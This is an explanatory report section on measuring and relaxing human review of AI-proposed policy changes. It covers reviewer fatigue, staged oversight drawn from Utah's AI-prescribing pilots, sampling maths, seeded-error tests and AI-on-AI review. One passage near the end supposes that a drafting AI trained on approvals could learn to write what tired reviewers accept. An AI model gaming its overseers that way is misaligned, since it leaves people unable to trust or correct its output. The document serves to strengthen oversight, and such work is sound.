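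## When can advance review be relaxed, and how can its quality be measured?

A company can relax advance review for one kind of policy change at a time, if many changes of that kind have passed full review, a mistake would do little harm, and tests show that reviewers notice mistakes. The tests matter because a long run of approvals can mean either that the AI's recommendations are good or that nobody is reading them.

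### What volume does to reviewers

Suppose a large company's AI system proposes 400 policy changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review. Full review needs about 133 hours a week, which is more than four people can do if each spends 30 hours a week reviewing. Two people working those hours would have only nine minutes for each change. Unless someone approves hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer changes, they will have to hurry.

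Software companies have already faced this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The firm measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

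The firm reached its goal in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests (approximate) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
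| Approved by a person without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with a human reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A manager who counted only the comments would have thought review was getting stronger.

At the firm, reversals of earlier changes did not become more common as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though their measures miss incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Reviewers who approve a change without comment may also have read it carefully. The findings come from a single firm that was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

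The flat reversal rate is less reassuring for policy changes than for code changes. Developers reverse a bad code change because something breaks and somebody notices. A new retention rule that keeps customers' passport photos for too long doesn't break anything, so people are less likely to notice the problem and reverse the rule.

Reviewing many changes may also make people worse at reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues, who described approval fatigue, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve a machine's work lose the attention and skill they need to judge it. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research but includes no experiment of its own. They recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewing related actions in one batch. Batching would suit policy work because a reviewer who sees 12 retention changes to the same database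 together can judge their total effect.

### Relaxing review in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an app from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

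According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve every prescription in the app's first stage. To advance, the app's decisions must match the physicians' in at least 95% of cases, and it must miss no "hard stops", the cases it must block or refer to a doctor, such as a pregnant patient. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the state must approve each move to lighter review. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews, so Nolla doesn't fully control the evidence for relaxing them.

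A company could copy this structure for its policy changes, but automation bias raises the agreement rate if reviewers see the AI's answer before they form their own. Careless reviewers would then qualify the system for lighter review sooner than careful ones. Reviewers should therefore record their own answer first in at least some of the cases counted in the agreement rate.

The hard-stop test is better because it measures the mistakes that matter most, but a small number of cases limits what we can conclude from it. If ten of the first 100 patients had a condition that should stop the app, and the app caught all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such cases, because a system with a 26% miss rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time.

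Utah's earlier pilots, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, show the value of keeping a separate record for each kind of case. The company Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of AI Policy now requires 250 within each group of medications. Under the original rule, a good record on common, easy drugs could have led to relaxed review for difficult ones. Similarly, 250 correct address changes are not evidence that a company's AI system can set retention periods.

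The standard should also rise with the possible harm. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards.

The severity of disagreements matters as well as their number. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in Doctronic's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that the company graded its reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A company should also grade its rejected policy changes, because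 one proposal that would have given the sales team access to medical records is more worrying than fifty disagreements over wording.

Staged relaxation works only for changes that are frequent and similar. At ten joint approvals a month, the retailer would need just over two years to collect 250 cases, and those would mix thresholds, retention periods and new uses of data. By then the law and the AI model would have changed. The retailer should keep advance review for changes that need joint approval.

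### Trying a rule without enforcing it

A trial mode, such as Microsoft's report-only mode for sign-in rules, tests a proposed rule on live events while the old rule stays in force. Microsoft advises administrators to test a change by copying the existing rule, editing the copy and running it in report-only mode. A dashboard then shows the results of both rules side by side for the same users and period.

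The trial can continue during the release. Microsoft's Conditional Access agent turns on a second copy of the rule for one set of groups at a time, while the original stays in report-only mode for everyone and keeps collecting data. If the success rate falls below 90%, the enforced copy returns to report-only mode. Microsoft cancels the rollout if anyone changes the rule's access requirements partway through, so nobody can release a different rule from the one that was approved.

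A trial mode has an advantage over a backtest because it uses current events, including kinds of fraud or work that didn't exist last year. The retailer could run its proposed fraud threshold of 0.80 in trial mode for two months. The software would list the accounts it would have suspended, and the fraud analyst could later check which were fraudulent.

Like a backtest, though, a trial can't show how people would respond. Microsoft's log can record that a user would have had to give a second proof of identity, but not whether the user could have given it. For a rule that loosens access, the log would show who would gain access to a file, but not what they would do with it. The retailer can't run its plan to keep support chats for two years in trial mode, because the trial would require actually keeping the chats.

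Trials can also have side effects, even when they enforce nothing. Microsoft warns that a report-only rule about approved devices may repeatedly prompt people on Macs and phones to choose a security certificate. Someone should check how a trial will affect users and their data before it starts.

### What a random sample can find

Once a company stops reviewing every change, it usually checks a sample. If a share *p* of changes is flawed, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes contains at least one flawed change is

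1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one change is sound, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* are sound. If 2% of changes are flawed, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reviewing that sample takes 50 hours at 20 minutes per change. (The formula assumes a pool much larger than the sample. For 150 of a single week's 400 changes, the chance is about 98%.)

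The reviewer still has to notice the flaw. If reviewers notice 60% of flaws, the chance of finding at least one flaw in the sample drops from 95% to 84%. The company would need to check about 250 changes to get back to 95%.

Random samples are much worse at finding rare flaws, which may be the most serious ones.

| Share of changes with the flaw | Chance that a sample of 150 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
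|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 95% | About 150 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 53% | About 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | About 3,000 |

At 400 changes a week, a flaw that affects one change in 1,000 would occur about 21 times a year. Checking 3,000 changes would take 1,000 hours, and reviewers would find the flaw only after the change had taken effect. Utah's final stage has the same limit, since a 10% sample misses any given dangerous prescription nine times out of ten. Meta's audits of its automated decisions would too if the company chose the cases at random.

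Changes that could do serious harm still need advance review. Reviewers can estimate how often the remaining changes go wrong by checking a random sample. Checking only suspicious-looking changes would find more flaws per hour but couldn't give a fair estimate of the overall rate.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The override rate alone doesn't show how many flawed recommendations reviewers miss. Suppose they reject 20 of every 1,000 AI recommendations, an override rate of 2%. If 20 of the 1,000 were flawed, the reviewers may have caught them all. If 100 were flawed, they may have caught 20 and approved the other 80.

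A falling override rate is no easier to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped disagreeing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking other signs alongside it. Reviewers may be paying less attention if they approve as often as before but take less time, spend no longer on complicated changes than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can also have innocent explanations, since experienced people work faster too. A manager can use them to decide where to look, but can't tell from them how many errors got through.

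### Measuring detection with seeded errors

Seeded errors provide the missing number because the company knows about them in advance. For example, someone could plant a draft DPIA with the claim that support chats contain no payment details, even though the sample chats in the same file show card numbers. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 such errors, their detection rate is 60%.

With only 50 tests, chance has a large effect. The usual approximation for a 95% range is

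d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/m),

where *d* is the measured detection rate and *m* the number of seeded errors. For 30 out of 50, this gives roughly 46% to 74%. That is precise enough to rule out reviewers who catch only one error in five, but not to show that one team is better than another whose rate is 70%. With 200 seeded errors and the same rate, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The company can then estimate how many of the AI's real recommendations are flawed. It also needs to know how often reviewers reject sound changes, which it can measure by mixing in changes that experts have already checked thoroughly. Let *o* be the override rate on real recommendations, *e* the share of those that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound changes that reviewers reject. Then

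o = e·d + (1 − e)·f, so e = (o − f)/(d − f).

With an override rate of 2%, a detection rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 0.5%, about 25 of every 1,000 recommendations are flawed. Reviewers stop 15 of these, and the other ten take effect. At 400 recommendations a week, about 200 flawed changes take effect each year. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, the true number could be anywhere from about five to 18 per 1,000 recommendations.

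The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the company will overrate its reviewers. People also tend to plant the kinds of error they already know about, and reviewers may do worse on a kind nobody has thought of. The best source of errors to plant is probably the company's own history, especially errors that reached customers because reviewers missed them. The set should include both omissions and false statements, and the company should report the results for each separately, because a team could catch nearly every false citation but hardly any missing obligations.

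Planting five errors a week among 400 changes would take about an hour and 40 minutes of review time and produce 50 results in ten weeks. Someone outside the review team should write the errors and keep a list of them. The software must also block planted changes from taking effect when a reviewer approves them, so that the test doesn't cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

In its oversight checklist, the EDPS also recommends planting anomalies, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a rotation or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working mainly to score well. If reviewers lose pay for every planted error they miss, they can protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual. This would raise the detection rate but block many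 good changes, which is another reason to measure false rejections. A company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, promptly show them the ones they missed, and use the results mainly to improve the process.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Reviewers who rarely do the underlying work may gradually lose the ability to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system does more, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. The problem is worse for new employees, who may never learn the work. A privacy officer who has only ever edited AI drafts would lack the experience that probably helped the child-welfare workers notice wrong scores.

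One objection is that people will adapt to AI, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that a person must authorise while it runs. This reply is good for agents that act continuously but weaker for advance review of a policy change, where the reviewer evaluates a document and can take a week over it. Reviewers of policy changes may therefore adapt better than people who supervise agents in real time, but they still need to know what a good DPIA contains, and reading AI drafts may not teach them that.

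The suggested remedy is regular practice without AI, which maintains people's skills. At the retailer, the compliance officer could write one DPIA a month unaided, and a fraud analyst could set a threshold from the raw data. If the AI system does the same task separately, a colleague can compare the two results to see what the AI missed, knowing that its answer didn't influence the person's work. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues likewise include preserving human oversight skills among the six capabilities a bank needs to govern its AI agents.

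Weak review can also make the AI worse. If a company uses approvals to train its drafting system, the system may learn to write what tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed. The company can reduce this risk by training only on changes that someone has checked independently.

### Can a second AI do the reviewing?

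The software company in He and colleagues' study dealt with its shortage of reviewers largely by using AI to review code, and it eventually let software approve some changes. A second AI is cheap to run and doesn't get tired, but it may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the proposal.

The best available evidence comes from the review of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms.

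When the AI reviewers raised a point that no human had made, it was correct 82% of the time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference on AI. In a survey about the trial, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught (14% disagreed).

So a second AI is useful as an extra reviewer but a poor replacement for a person. A third AI would probably add less than a second person, because AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do. These studies measured which criticisms reviewers made, not which serious errors they all missed, and the results may differ for reviews of policy changes.

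A company can use the seeded errors to test how well its human and AI reviewers work in combination. Suppose the human reviewers miss 20 of 50 errors and the AI reviewer misses 15. If their mistakes were independent, about six errors would get past both (20 × 15 ÷ 50), and together they would catch 88%. If 12 get past both, the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and together they catch only 76%.

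The AI reviewer should be able to delay a change or send it to a person, but not to approve one that needs human approval.

### Results that should restore full review

Before a company starts lighter review, it should decide what would end it, because the company will later be used to the savings. In Utah's prescribing pilots, a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event pauses the automatic route and brings back physician review of every case. The company must report the event within 24 hours.

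For policy changes, the right response depends on whether the AI, the sorting of changes or the reviewers went wrong.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| An automatic change causes serious harm | Restore advance review for that kind of change the same day, and check earlier changes of the same kind |
| A sample contains a change that a person should have approved | Restore advance review for similar changes until someone corrects the sorting rule |
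| The error rate in a random sample exceeds the agreed limit | Restore advance review for that kind of change, and start counting successes again from zero |
| The AI model, the law or an important data source changes | Treat the affected kinds of change as new |
| Reviewers catch too few seeded errors | Cut the number of changes per reviewer, improve the evidence they see or add a different expert |

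A change of model belongs in the table because the old version's record may not apply to the new one. TechTarget describes a commentary on the Doctronic pilot in which Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns that, once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to alter it significantly without the scrutiny it first received. The model that Simpson and colleagues tested on legal rules gave different answers within weeks, though its name hadn't changed. A company should therefore rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly, even when the vendor hasn't announced an update.

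Poor results on seeded errors need a different response from poor results on other measures, because sending more changes to reviewers who already miss errors would probably make them miss more. Until review improves, the company should hold back the riskier changes rather than rely on a review it knows doesn't work.

Restoring full review also requires enough reviewers. If the company with 400 changes a week automates 300 of them and keeps only enough staff for the other 100, it has about 33 hours of review a week and would suddenly need 133. It could train staff in other departments to help, or limit how many changes the AI system may propose. If neither is enough, unreviewed changes should wait while the old rules stay in force, except for urgent temporary changes that protect people.
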